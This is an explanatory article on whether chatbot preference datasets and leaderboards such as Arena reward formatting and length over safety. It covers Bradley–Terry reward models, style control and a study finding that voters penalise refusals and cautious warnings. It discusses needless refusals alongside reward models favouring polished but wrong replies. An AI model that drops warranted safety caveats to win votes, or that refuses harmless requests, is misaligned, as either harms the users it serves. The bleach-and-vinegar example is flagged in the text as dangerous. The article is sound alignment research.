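# Do human preference datasets reward formatting over safety?

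## How votes on chatbot replies become training data

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two replies and a label showing which reply was preferred. Developers use these datasets to train chatbots to give replies people like and to rank finished models. The label usually doesn't show why someone preferred a reply, so a vote for accuracy looks the same in the data as a vote for headings, bold type and a tidy list.

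A reply's formatting is its visible layout, such as headings, lists and bold text, which chatbots usually write in a simple markup called Markdown. Style includes formatting, length and tone, but not content. The question is whether voters respond more strongly to formatting than to safety-related content, and whether they sometimes prefer the unsafe reply. If they do, a chatbot trained on their votes can learn the same priorities.

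### From one vote to a trained chatbot

Chatbots are trained on preferences late in their development. A language model first learns to continue text, which does not yet make it a good assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through post-training, which Lambert divides into imitation of good example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. Rewarding good layout is therefore a defect only when it comes at the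 expense of something more important.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners to combine to remove a stubborn bathroom stain. Reply A has a heading, bold product names and a numbered list, and one item recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. Reply B is two plain sentences explaining that this mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas and advising the user to use one product at a time. The user skims both and votes for A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two replies and the label "A preferred", with no label identifying the bleach advice as dangerous.

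A reward model learns from many thousands of such rows. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reply's score. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If one reply scores 2.5 and another scores 1.5, the gap is 1, and the first reply's chance of winning the vote is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a score has no meaning on its own.

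Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it gives to the recorded votes. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the voter chose A and 1.31 if the voter chose B. In the cleaning example, training raises A's score relative to B's. It could do this by rewarding the heading, the list, the extra length or the bleach advice, and a single pair doesn't determine which. Over many pairs, the reward model learns to rely on whatever predicts votes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, an analysis of seven preference datasets, that a model can learn a property even if it doesn't cause people's choices.

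Reward models can prefer a polished reply even when it contains errors. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a test question about how US presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other gives a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, and the paper's reward models strongly preferred it. The polish was in the prose rather than in any headings. People had written both replies, whereas the reward models had trained only on machine-written ones. This example doesn't show that the failure is common.

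The last step changes the chatbot itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO calculates a reply's score by dividing its current probability by its probability at the start of training, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. It then applies the Bradley–Terry penalty directly to the pairs. With either method, the vote on the cleaning question nudges the chatbot towards writing like reply A.

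The same formula also ranks models on the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). There, each model gets a score instead of each reply, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A trait that wins votes is therefore rewarded in training and also raises a model's position on the leaderboard.

### Who voted, and on what

Most of the evidence comes from the datasets below, the same seven that Movva and colleagues analysed (they pooled the two Arena releases). The datasets differ in who judged the replies and what instructions the judges received, and these differences matter a good deal.

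| Dataset | Who judged | Prompts | What the judges did | Where the replies came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 100K and 140K | Visitors to the Arena website | Anything the visitor typed | Voted for the better reply, "tie" or "both are bad", with no criteria | Two anonymous models out of dozens |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | Requests for help; attempts to provoke harmful replies | Chose the more helpful and honest reply; in the provocation task, the more harmful one | Anthropic's language models of 2022 |
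| PKU-SafeRLHF | People together with a language model | Questions, many on harmful subjects | Judged several attributes, which one version merges into a single choice | Models of the Llama family |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | Free choice, personal values or controversies | Rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | 21 models, under instructions to stay within 50 words |
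| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Some set in advance, some their own | Chose the best of four replies | A model asked for replies with diverse values, plus a default Llama reply on the first turn |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | Reddit users | Posts on Reddit | Upvoted comments | Other Reddit users |
| Tulu 3 mixture | GPT-4o, a language model | A broad mix of instructions | Rated replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and similar criteria | The model in training and other models |

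A language model supplied the table's Tulu 3 labels, so any preference for formatting in them would be the model's. PKU-SafeRLHF mixes human and machine annotation. The Reddit labels come from human votes, but voters didn't have to compare two comments side by side. Movva and colleagues counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it was paired with.

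Arena comes closest to ordinary use. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site sets no prompts and gives voters no rubric, because a consistent standard is hard to impose on so many people. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The 140K release covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Voters in that period could continue a conversation after voting, and two newly drawn models then both received the winning reply as context. An early preference for one kind of reply can therefore affect later comparisons, although about 70% of the votes were the first in their session.

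In HH-RLHF, by contrast, crowdworkers had one of two tasks. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. In the harmfulness task, known as red-teaming, workers tried to draw harmful replies out of the model and picked the worse of two, so training has to treat the other reply as the better one. Bai and colleagues later regretted this design because it taught their models what to avoid but gave few examples of good answers to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. The votes are also noisy. The company's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

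Movva and colleagues also removed non-English prompts and questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding. In the newer part of the Arena 140K data, LMArena classed about a quarter of prompts as coding, and only slightly more than half were in English. The study's results on Arena therefore cover only English requests for advice, opinions, creative writing and similar help.

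### What a dataset can measure and what its votes express

A vote can show a preference for a feature only if the two replies differ in that feature. If both replies to every prompt have headings, or neither does, even a million votes can't show whether people prefer headings. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict which reply wins the vote its expressed preferences.

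*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Community Alignment, compared 21 language models' answers to everyday questions with the preferences of 15,000 survey participants in five countries. People varied a great deal in whether they preferred, say, religious or secular comfort after a loss, but the models' answers did not vary as much. When the researchers drew four replies from one model at random, as is usual, on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. In most of the randomly drawn sets, an annotator who wanted a traditional answer could not have voted for one.

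The same limit applies to formatting. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues limited replies to 50 words so that length would not confound people's ratings, which also leaves little room for headings. Chiang and colleagues count an average of 79 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply in HH-RLHF, against 269 on Arena. If formatting has a weak effect in PRISM or HH-RLHF, the judges may not have cared about layout, or they may hardly ever have seen a real difference in it.

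A feature's prevalence is the share of preference pairs in which the replies differ on that feature. Its win-rate effect is the change in a reply's predicted chance of winning when that reply has the feature and its rival does not. For example, an effect of +10 percentage points raises an even chance to about 60%. A feature with low prevalence and a huge effect determines few votes overall, but nearly all of the votes where the replies differ on it. Refusals, replies that decline the request, may fit this pattern because most people don't ask for anything a chatbot would decline.

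### Three claims and the evidence they need

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that voters prefer formatted replies, that they vote against refusals, and that they favor formatting over safety when the two conflict.

To show that formatting wins votes, analysts need to compare replies with different amounts of formatting while holding everything else equal. This is difficult with recorded votes. Prompts on Arena almost never recur across pairs of models, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes, so analysts can't look up how the same answer fared with and without headings. Better models may also format more, which would make headings seem to win votes that were really for better answers. Analysts can adjust for length and model strength, but not for factors they don't think to include. A cleaner test is to change only the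 layout of a reply and have people vote again.

A vote against a refusal is a vote against safe behaviour only if the request was harmful, so a vote against a chatbot that refuses to discuss a crime novel doesn't count. The relevant evidence is pairs in which one reply declines and the other complies, sorted by whether the request was harmful and whether the compliant reply was too. Pairs with harmful requests may be scarce on Arena, where an automatic filter flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe in data described by Chiang and colleagues. Votes also depend on what voters are asked to judge. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness votes did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness votes, and vice versa. Arena asks only which reply is better, and many users probably read that as a question about helpfulness.

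The claim that formatting outweighs safety needs the most evidence. Movva and colleagues found a gain for Markdown formatting and a larger loss for refusing on Arena, but these are averages over different sets of pairs, so they don't show how voters choose between a plain, safe reply and a well-formatted, unsafe one. Even direct comparisons of such replies can mislead. Suppose that, in the Bradley–Terry formula, formatting adds 0.8 to a reply's score and safe content adds 0.5. The formatted, unsafe reply then leads by 0.3 and wins 57% of the time, so formatting has overridden a preference for safety. If voters dislike the safe reply, so that safe content subtracts 0.5, the formatted, unsafe reply leads by 1.3 and wins 79% of the time. In that case formatting has not overridden a preference for safety, because voters would have favored the unsafe reply without it.

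Removing the layout from both replies distinguishes the two cases. The safe reply then wins 62% of votes in the first case, and the unsafe reply wins 62% in the second. A proper test therefore varies layout and safety independently on the same prompts and checks whether the winner changes. Refusals make this harder because they tend to be short and plain, so a dislike of refusals in recorded votes can be mistaken for a preference for formatting, or vice versa.

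A reward model trained on these votes may amplify a slight preference in the data or fail to learn a strong one. A claim about trained chatbots therefore needs an experiment in which researchers alter the reply pairs, train models on the original and altered versions, and compare the results.

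## Formatting in recorded votes, measured with features chosen in advance

Researchers can use recorded votes to test whether formatting helps replies win. They choose a few features, such as length or number of headings, measure them in every preference pair and check whether replies with more of them win more often. The operators of Arena and of a rival leaderboard have done this, as have several academic groups. All found that longer and more formatted replies tend to win, though it is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from the formatting.

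### Separating style from model strength

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post from the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a method called style control. On the ordinary leaderboard, a model can raise its score either by answering well or by writing long, neatly laid-out replies. Style control estimates the two contributions separately by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

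P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4))

Here βA and βB are the two models' scores. Each z is the difference between the two replies on one of four features: length in tokens, Markdown headers, bold elements and list elements. The γ values measure how much each difference matters, and the regression estimates them from the votes together with the scores. If the replies match on all four features, every z is zero and only the models' scores count.

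The differences are relative. For length, the calculation is

z = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

followed by a rescaling that makes the coefficients of different features comparable. A 520-token reply against a 500-token one gives 20/1020, or about 0.02. A 40-token reply against a 20-token one gives 20/60, or about 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. This fits how people read, since few would notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer.

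LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the Markdown features alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that the Markdown effects were secondary. If its units are standard deviations, as is usual in such rescaling, then between equally strong models, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time. A reply of equal length that is one standard deviation ahead on each of lists, headers and bold wins about 52%.

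The three Markdown coefficients add up to 0.211 when the regression leaves out length, but only 0.074 when it includes length. About two-thirds of the apparent effect of formatting therefore disappears in a comparison of replies of similar length. Much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for long replies, or for something else that long replies tend to have. The remaining effect is also based on simple counts, which don't distinguish a list that suits the question from one that doesn't.

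Even small coefficients could change the ranking because many models were so close. Five of the models that LMSYS compared shared sixth place before the correction. These were some of the overall ranks in August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
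| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When the regression already controlled for length, adding the Markdown features moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 10th and GPT-4o mini from 8th to 11th. On the subset of hard prompts, controlling for both length and Markdown moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st and GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th. Formatting had little influence on the average vote, but it noticeably affected developers competing for a few places on the leaderboard.

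The pattern persisted into 2025. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to the regression. The coefficient for length was 0.238, and those for headers, lists and bold were 0.029, 0.020 and 0.014. A very positive tone had about the same coefficient as headers, 0.029. The coefficient for a negative tone was −0.043, larger in size than any of the formatting coefficients. Their "negative" category includes slightly dismissive replies, so it may contain some refusals, but they didn't measure refusals separately. LMArena also found the style coefficients fairly stable in its data from the spring and summer of 2025.

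Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. But the correction doesn't automatically carry over from one kind of task to another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Style control also changes only the rankings, not the released votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on those votes has to deal with style separately.

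Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that applies a similar regression to votes from registered users of the company's own chat application. The application occasionally shows users a reply from their current model next to one from another model, without naming either. The regression includes the differences in token count, total number of Markdown elements and loading time, as well as a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation.

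Scale AI found that users favored longer replies, richer formatting and longer loading times. Before any adjustment, replies 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of comparisons, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, but controlling for Markdown alone left it first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text through the interface Scale used, rose from ninth to fifth under the Markdown control. Controlling for all three features returned it to ninth. A model's rank can depend heavily on which features analysts control for.

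### Counts and trait ratings without adjustment

Other studies compare winning and losing replies directly, one feature at a time. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for 49,865 pairs from Arena-55K, an earlier release of Arena votes. Preferred replies averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Preferred replies also used bold and lists more often, and 18.5% of them contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of rejected replies.

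The instructions given to a judge may affect how strongly it favors longer replies. In the same counts, preferred replies were 36% longer than rejected ones in data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers. They were only 13% longer in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 first scored each reply on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these specific criteria drew attention away from format. That is plausible, but the two datasets also have different prompts and replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

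Counts like these make no allowance for which models wrote the replies, or for the overlap between length and formatting.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, replaced counts with judgements by a language model. They took 10,000 English conversations from Arena votes cast between June and August 2024 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as structured formatting or confidence. They then compared these choices with the human votes, using a measure they call strength:

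strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Agreement is the share of votes that went to the reply with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotating model detected a difference in that trait. Strength combines the two and runs from −1 to 1. If replies differ on a trait in 80% of pairs, and voters choose the reply with more of it in 60% of those, the strength is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.8, or 0.16.

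Structured formatting had the highest strength on Arena, at 0.17, followed by verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and providing examples and making confident statements (0.10 each). LMSYS found that formatting matters far less than length, but the two analyses measure different things. Findeis and colleagues assess each trait on its own, so a reply that is both long and structured counts towards both. The LMSYS coefficients for formatting also rise sharply when length is left out. A language model asked which reply has more structure can judge the whole layout, which a count of headers and list elements captures only roughly.

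Annotators outside Arena also preferred structured formatting. Findeis and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs. The strength of structured formatting was 0.22 to 0.23 for the experts, slightly higher for the non-experts at 0.25 to 0.26, and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may rely more on simple rules of thumb.

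### Harmlessness, admitted limits and refusals

Style control has no term for safety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to put safety and formatting into one regression, in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They drew about 5,200 pairs from an early Arena release, including 400 whose requests automatic tools had flagged as unsafe or toxic. GPT-4 Turbo annotated both replies for most of 29 properties, including how harmless and well formatted they were and how far they admitted the model's limits. The researchers measured length directly.

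For each property, Li and colleagues recorded +1 if the first reply did better, −1 if the second did and 0 if they tied. They then fitted a logistic regression to the votes, separately for each of ten kinds of request and for the unsafe group. They initially assumed that each property has little effect, and adjusted this only as far as the votes required. The regression gives each property a weight, which converts into the chance that a reply wins when it does better on that property and equally well on all the others. A value of 50% means that the property makes no difference.

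Good formatting was among the three most preferred properties for only one of the ten kinds of request, advice, although it also made the top three when users expressed an opinion in their request. Length made the top three for four kinds: advice, conversation, factual questions and code. This fits LMSYS's ordering, which also put length ahead of formatting. Voters did respond to serious mistakes. Having fewer severe errors raised a reply's chance of winning to 63% on average, whereas having fewer minor errors made almost no difference.

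On unsafe requests, the three least preferred properties were politeness, harmlessness and admitting limits. Li and colleagues infer that users want answers to all their queries, even unsafe ones. If they are right, an unsafe reply wouldn't need good formatting to beat a safe one, because users weren't voting for safety.

Several details weaken that inference. "Admitting limits" covers statements such as "I cannot do something", which probably include many refusals but also include admissions of having no internet access. The tools that selected the 400 requests looked for toxic content as well as danger, so some requests may have been rude but not harmful. Replies also differed little in harmlessness, with an average rating of 2.90 out of 3 across the whole dataset, and harmlessness ranked near the bottom for advice and creative writing too. When nearly every reply is harmless, harmlessness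 may rank low only because it rarely affected the choice.

In the Arena sample studied by Findeis and colleagues, voters also tended to vote against refusals. Refusing to answer had a strength of −0.05, as did acknowledging limits or uncertainty. That is less than a third the size of the figure for structured formatting, but it doesn't show that voters cared less about refusals, because strength depends on both how often a trait varies and how consistently people vote on it. If one reply refused more than the other in 6% of pairs, and voters chose the more compliant reply in 90% of those, the strength would be −0.8 × 0.06, or about −0.05. Voters could therefore have strongly disliked refusals in the few pairs where they occurred. Findeis and colleagues didn't separate refusals of harmful requests from needless refusals, so the figure includes votes against both.

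None of these regressions tests whether formatting can reverse a safety judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs treats each property's influence as independent and may miss interactions. Formatting might help a dangerous answer more than a safe one, for instance by making its instructions easier to follow, but a single average weight for formatting would hide the difference.

### Better answers, stronger models and missing features

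A longer or better-formatted reply may also be a better one. If someone asks for a comparison of five laptops, a reply that covers all five will probably have more list items than one that covers two. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be correct. Style control would attribute some of that advantage to length, so it can overcorrect and penalize models for useful detail. Both LMSYS and Chen and colleagues describe their analyses as observational, and LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure how much length and Markdown matter on their own.

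A related objection is that stronger models may format more. This objection is strongest against the raw counts and the trait measurements, which ignore which model wrote each reply. Style control partly addresses it by giving each model its own score, which absorbs that model's average advantage. The style coefficients then depend largely on how votes change when the style difference between the same models is larger or smaller than usual. Answer quality remains a problem, because a model may write more on the questions it understands best.

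In a blog analysis of the Arena 140K votes, Liu (2026) tested the objection on evenly matched models. Liu predicted winners from 11 features of the text, including word count, headers, bold, bullet points and hedging, without using what the replies said. Liu scored the predictions by how often they ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The style features scored 65.6% across all decisive votes. They still scored 58.5% when the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, while predictions based on those win rates scored 53%.

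Differences in model strength are therefore unlikely to explain the whole association. Word count mattered much less in the close contests, where its coefficient was 0.14 instead of 0.58, while paragraph structure and bullet points mattered more. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong, because 58.5% is only modestly better than guessing and the features include more than formatting. Two models with equal win rates can also give answers of very different quality to the same question.

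Scale AI found that replies that took longer to load did better, even though few people enjoy waiting. It suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that some unmeasured factor may explain the association. Formatting could likewise be associated with votes because voters trust it as a cue, or because more careful answers tend to have more of it.

Finally, a regression can only measure the features that someone has put into it. Arena added two terms in May 2026, after it began counting votes from direct chats that the site had turned into comparisons. It added them only after its staff noticed that these voters favored the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage when the earlier replies in the conversation came from the same company.

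For safety, the most important missing feature is one for refusals. LMSYS mentioned in 2024 that analysts could add words associated with refusal as a style feature, but it didn't include them in its own four features, and Chen and colleagues didn't add them in 2025. Without a refusal feature, the regression can count some votes against refusals as votes for length and formatting.

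## What automatic feature discovery found in the Arena votes

In automatic feature discovery, a program finds the ways in which the two replies in a pair tend to differ, so an analyst doesn't have to think of features such as refusals in advance. The analyst then tests which differences go with winning. Movva and colleagues built such a method, WIMHF, and named it after the title of their paper. On Arena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, and Markdown formatting had the third largest.

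### Turning two replies into a few readable differences

WIMHF first converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar wording and meaning close together. Movva and colleagues used an embedding model from OpenAI that gives 1,536 numbers per text. They then subtracted one reply's numbers from the other's:

difference = embedding of A − embedding of B

Much of what the replies have in common cancels out, and the remainder reflects how they differ. The remainder can't be interpreted in this form because no single number in it measures headings or politeness.

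A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the difference into features that people can interpret. One half of this small network turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values, and the other half rebuilds the original numbers from those values as closely as possible. In between, the network keeps an average of four values per pair and sets the rest to zero. It selects the largest values across a whole batch, so from 100 pairs it keeps 400 of the 3,200 values. Two very different replies may keep seven values, while two similar replies may keep only one. With so few values, the network rebuilds the differences best when each feature stands for something that recurs in many pairs.

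A positive feature value means reply A has more of the property, a negative value means reply B has more, and zero means there is no notable difference. For the question about household cleaners, where only reply A had a heading and a list, a Markdown feature would be positive and most other features would be zero. Standard SAEs do not allow negative values. When the researchers tried one, it learned many properties twice, once for each reply, so they changed the design.

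The votes play no part in this step. The researchers chose 32 features, far fewer than the tens of thousands in SAEs used to interpret the inner workings of language models. Larger versions contained more near-duplicates and predicted votes no better, but they also found more distinct features. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 128 features produced 72 distinct, well-described ones, while an SAE with 32 produced 24. A small SAE may therefore use a single feature for behaviors that differ in ways that matter for safety, such as refusing to write a crime story and refusing to explain how to commit the crime.

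WIMHF also leaves the prompt out of its embeddings. Adding it made almost no difference to how well they predicted Arena votes, perhaps because a reply often reveals what the user asked. The omission matters more for safety, because whether a refusal is right depends on the request, and the features reflect the request only when the reply reveals it.

Movva and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-5, to describe each feature. GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was especially strong and wrote a short phrase for what separated the replies, such as "refuses user's request". It did this five times with different samples. A smaller model then judged 300 other pairs against each phrase, answering +1 if the phrase fit reply A better, −1 if it fit B better and 0 if it fit neither. A phrase's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's actual values. The researchers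 kept the phrase with the highest fidelity for each feature, and dropped the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant after correcting for testing many features. On Arena, 22 of the 32 features remained.

That threshold is fairly low, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average fidelity across the seven datasets was 0.33. With simpler features, the same procedure averaged 0.20 using single embedding numbers and 0.13 using principal components, a standard way of compressing data. At 0.33, a description gives what a feature mostly tracks but will often be wrong about an individual pair. The researchers advise users to treat the descriptions as a starting point and to read examples.

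### From differences to effects on votes

The votes come in at the last step. For each feature separately, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γx))

Here z is the feature's value, x is the difference in word count between the replies, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote between replies of equal length. The regression leaves out ties. It resembles style control, except that it has no scores for the two models.

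A coefficient is hard to picture, so the researchers also calculated a win-rate effect. They set aside the pairs in which the feature is zero and replaced z with a simple switch, D, which is 1 if reply A has more of the property and 0 if reply B has more. The win-rate effect is then

P(A preferred, if D = 1) − P(A preferred, if D = 0)

averaged over the observed differences in length.

The effect compares how often a reply wins when it has the feature with how often it wins when its rival has it. Because the researchers shuffled which reply counts as A, the two probabilities add up to about 100%. An effect of +19 points means that the reply with more Markdown wins about 59.5% of the time and its rival about 40.5%. It doesn't mean that Markdown raises an even chance to 69%. An effect of −31 for refusals means that the refusing reply wins about 34.5% of the time.

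Each effect comes from a regression that includes only one feature and length. The refusal effect may therefore include some of the penalty for plain formatting, since refusals rarely have headings. The features don't all measure the same thing, because eight of the ten strongest Arena features remained significant when the researchers put all ten into one regression. None of these results show what caused a vote. The heading of the Arena table referred to features that "affect preference" in the October 2025 preprint, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 changed "affect" to "predict".

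### How much of the vote the features capture

If the SAE had missed whatever mattered most to voters, its features would predict votes badly. Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model, which can use anything in the prompt and replies. They trained the reward model on the same datasets, starting from a three-billion-parameter version of Llama. They scored both by AUC, the measure Liu used, on which guessing scores 0.5.

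Averaged over five datasets, the SAE features scored 0.672 and the reward models 0.766. On Arena the scores were much closer, at 0.700 and 0.716. The features' gain over chance on Arena was 0.200, which is 93% of the reward model's gain of 0.216. Across the five datasets, this share averaged 67%.

So on Arena the reward model found little that the readable features had missed. But the 93% is a large share of a small gain, since a reward model with an AUC of 0.716 still mispredicts many votes. The rest of the voting may reflect personal taste, carelessness or qualities that neither method detects. Liu's style features alone reached 0.656 on a broader sample of Arena votes. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but simple style measures evidently achieve a good part of the reward model's gain.

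The researchers ran further checks, mostly on other datasets. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose a reply, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. On HH-RLHF, two SAEs trained from different random starting points found similar features, including refusals. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed eight of the Arena features and rated all eight as clear and seven as helpful for understanding what people prefer.

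### The features that predicted Arena votes

Seven of the 22 Arena features were statistically significant predictors of votes. The table lists the four largest effects and several smaller ones that complicate them.

| What the reply does | Win-rate effect (points) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Frames its answer cautiously, with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 | 22% |
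| Uses Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| Gives a generic one-sentence refusal | −8 | 4% |
| Has no lists or multiple options | +6 | 22% |
| Is terse | +5 | 9% |
| Gives structured, detailed content with examples | +3 | 14% |
| Produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing | +1 | 8% |

The penalty for cautious framing may matter as much for safety as the penalty for refusing. A reply could count as cautious because it warns against mixing bleach and vinegar or because it hedges about which of two films is better. The feature doesn't separate useful warnings from needless hedging, so we can't conclude from the −21 penalty that voters dislike useful warnings. A chatbot trained on these votes might not learn the difference either, and could drop both.

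Formatting didn't always help. Replies without lists or multiple options did slightly better than replies with them, even though the general Markdown feature had a large positive effect. Similarly, Liu found that extra bullet points slightly lowered a reply's chance of winning in the 140K votes once the regression included length and the other features. One plausible reason is that someone who asks for a poem or a message to a friend wants one finished text rather than several options.

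The last row of the table fits badly with the rest. If voters penalize refusals by 31 points and the avoidance of sexual content by 14, then producing explicit content where the rival refuses should win by a wide margin. But it gained only 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The description may fit the feature poorly. The SAE may also have assigned the clearest refusals to its main refusal feature, leaving this one with pairs in which the replies differ less. Or some voters may have disliked explicit material they hadn't asked for. These results don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the idea that Arena voters pick erotic content whenever the alternative is a refusal.

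### The pairs in which refusals lost

Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest to check whether the average penalty for refusing came entirely from chatbots turning down harmless requests. They report that most of these pairs contained a correct refusal of a toxic request, that the other reply was often unsafe, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply.

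In all four published examples, the user wanted fiction with sexual, fetishistic or gruesome themes, and one model wrote it while the other declined. None of the users asked for instructions that could hurt someone outside the story. Readers will disagree about how unsafe the requests are. One prompt merely hints at cannibalism after a plane crash, and plenty of published novels go further. The examples are good evidence that some Arena votes reward content that a developer would want a chatbot to refuse, but much weaker evidence about requests for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm.

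They also come from the extreme end of the feature's range. Across all the pairs in which the feature was active, the refusing reply won about a third of the time. The feature was active in 16% of Arena pairs, but when the researchers had a language model look for explicit refusals, it found one in only 8.8%. The rest are probably partial refusals, deflections and SAE errors. Voters may therefore punish an outright refusal by more than 31 points. If the feature covered every explicit refusal and had no effect on votes in the other pairs, the figure for explicit refusals would be about 56 points.

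Some of the penalty surely comes from harmless requests. Chen and colleagues found that replies with a very negative tone beat mildly negative ones in 65% of their contests, which is odd if people simply like friendliness. They suggest that the very negative replies came from chatbots that played along with requests such as "Roast me", while the milder ones came from chatbots that deflected. A voter who asks for a joke insult and gets a lecture can reasonably vote against it, but that vote gives a developer no information about safety.

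A reply that avoids sexual content may do so by refusing, so the −14 in the sexual-content result could just be the refusal penalty again. Movva and colleagues added the refusal feature to the regression, and the preference for sexual content persisted. The effect also didn't change when they removed every pair in which either reply explicitly refused. Voters thus tended to favor the more sexual reply even when both models had complied. These checks cover only the sexual-content feature, so they don't show whether the refusal penalty is independent of formatting or whether the Markdown advantage is independent of refusals.

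Votes for formatting and votes against refusals may overlap. In three of the four published examples, the excerpt from the winning reply contains bold text, such as a title or a scene heading, while none of the excerpts from the refusals does. A vote for one of these winning replies counts both for formatting and against refusing, whatever the voter's reason.

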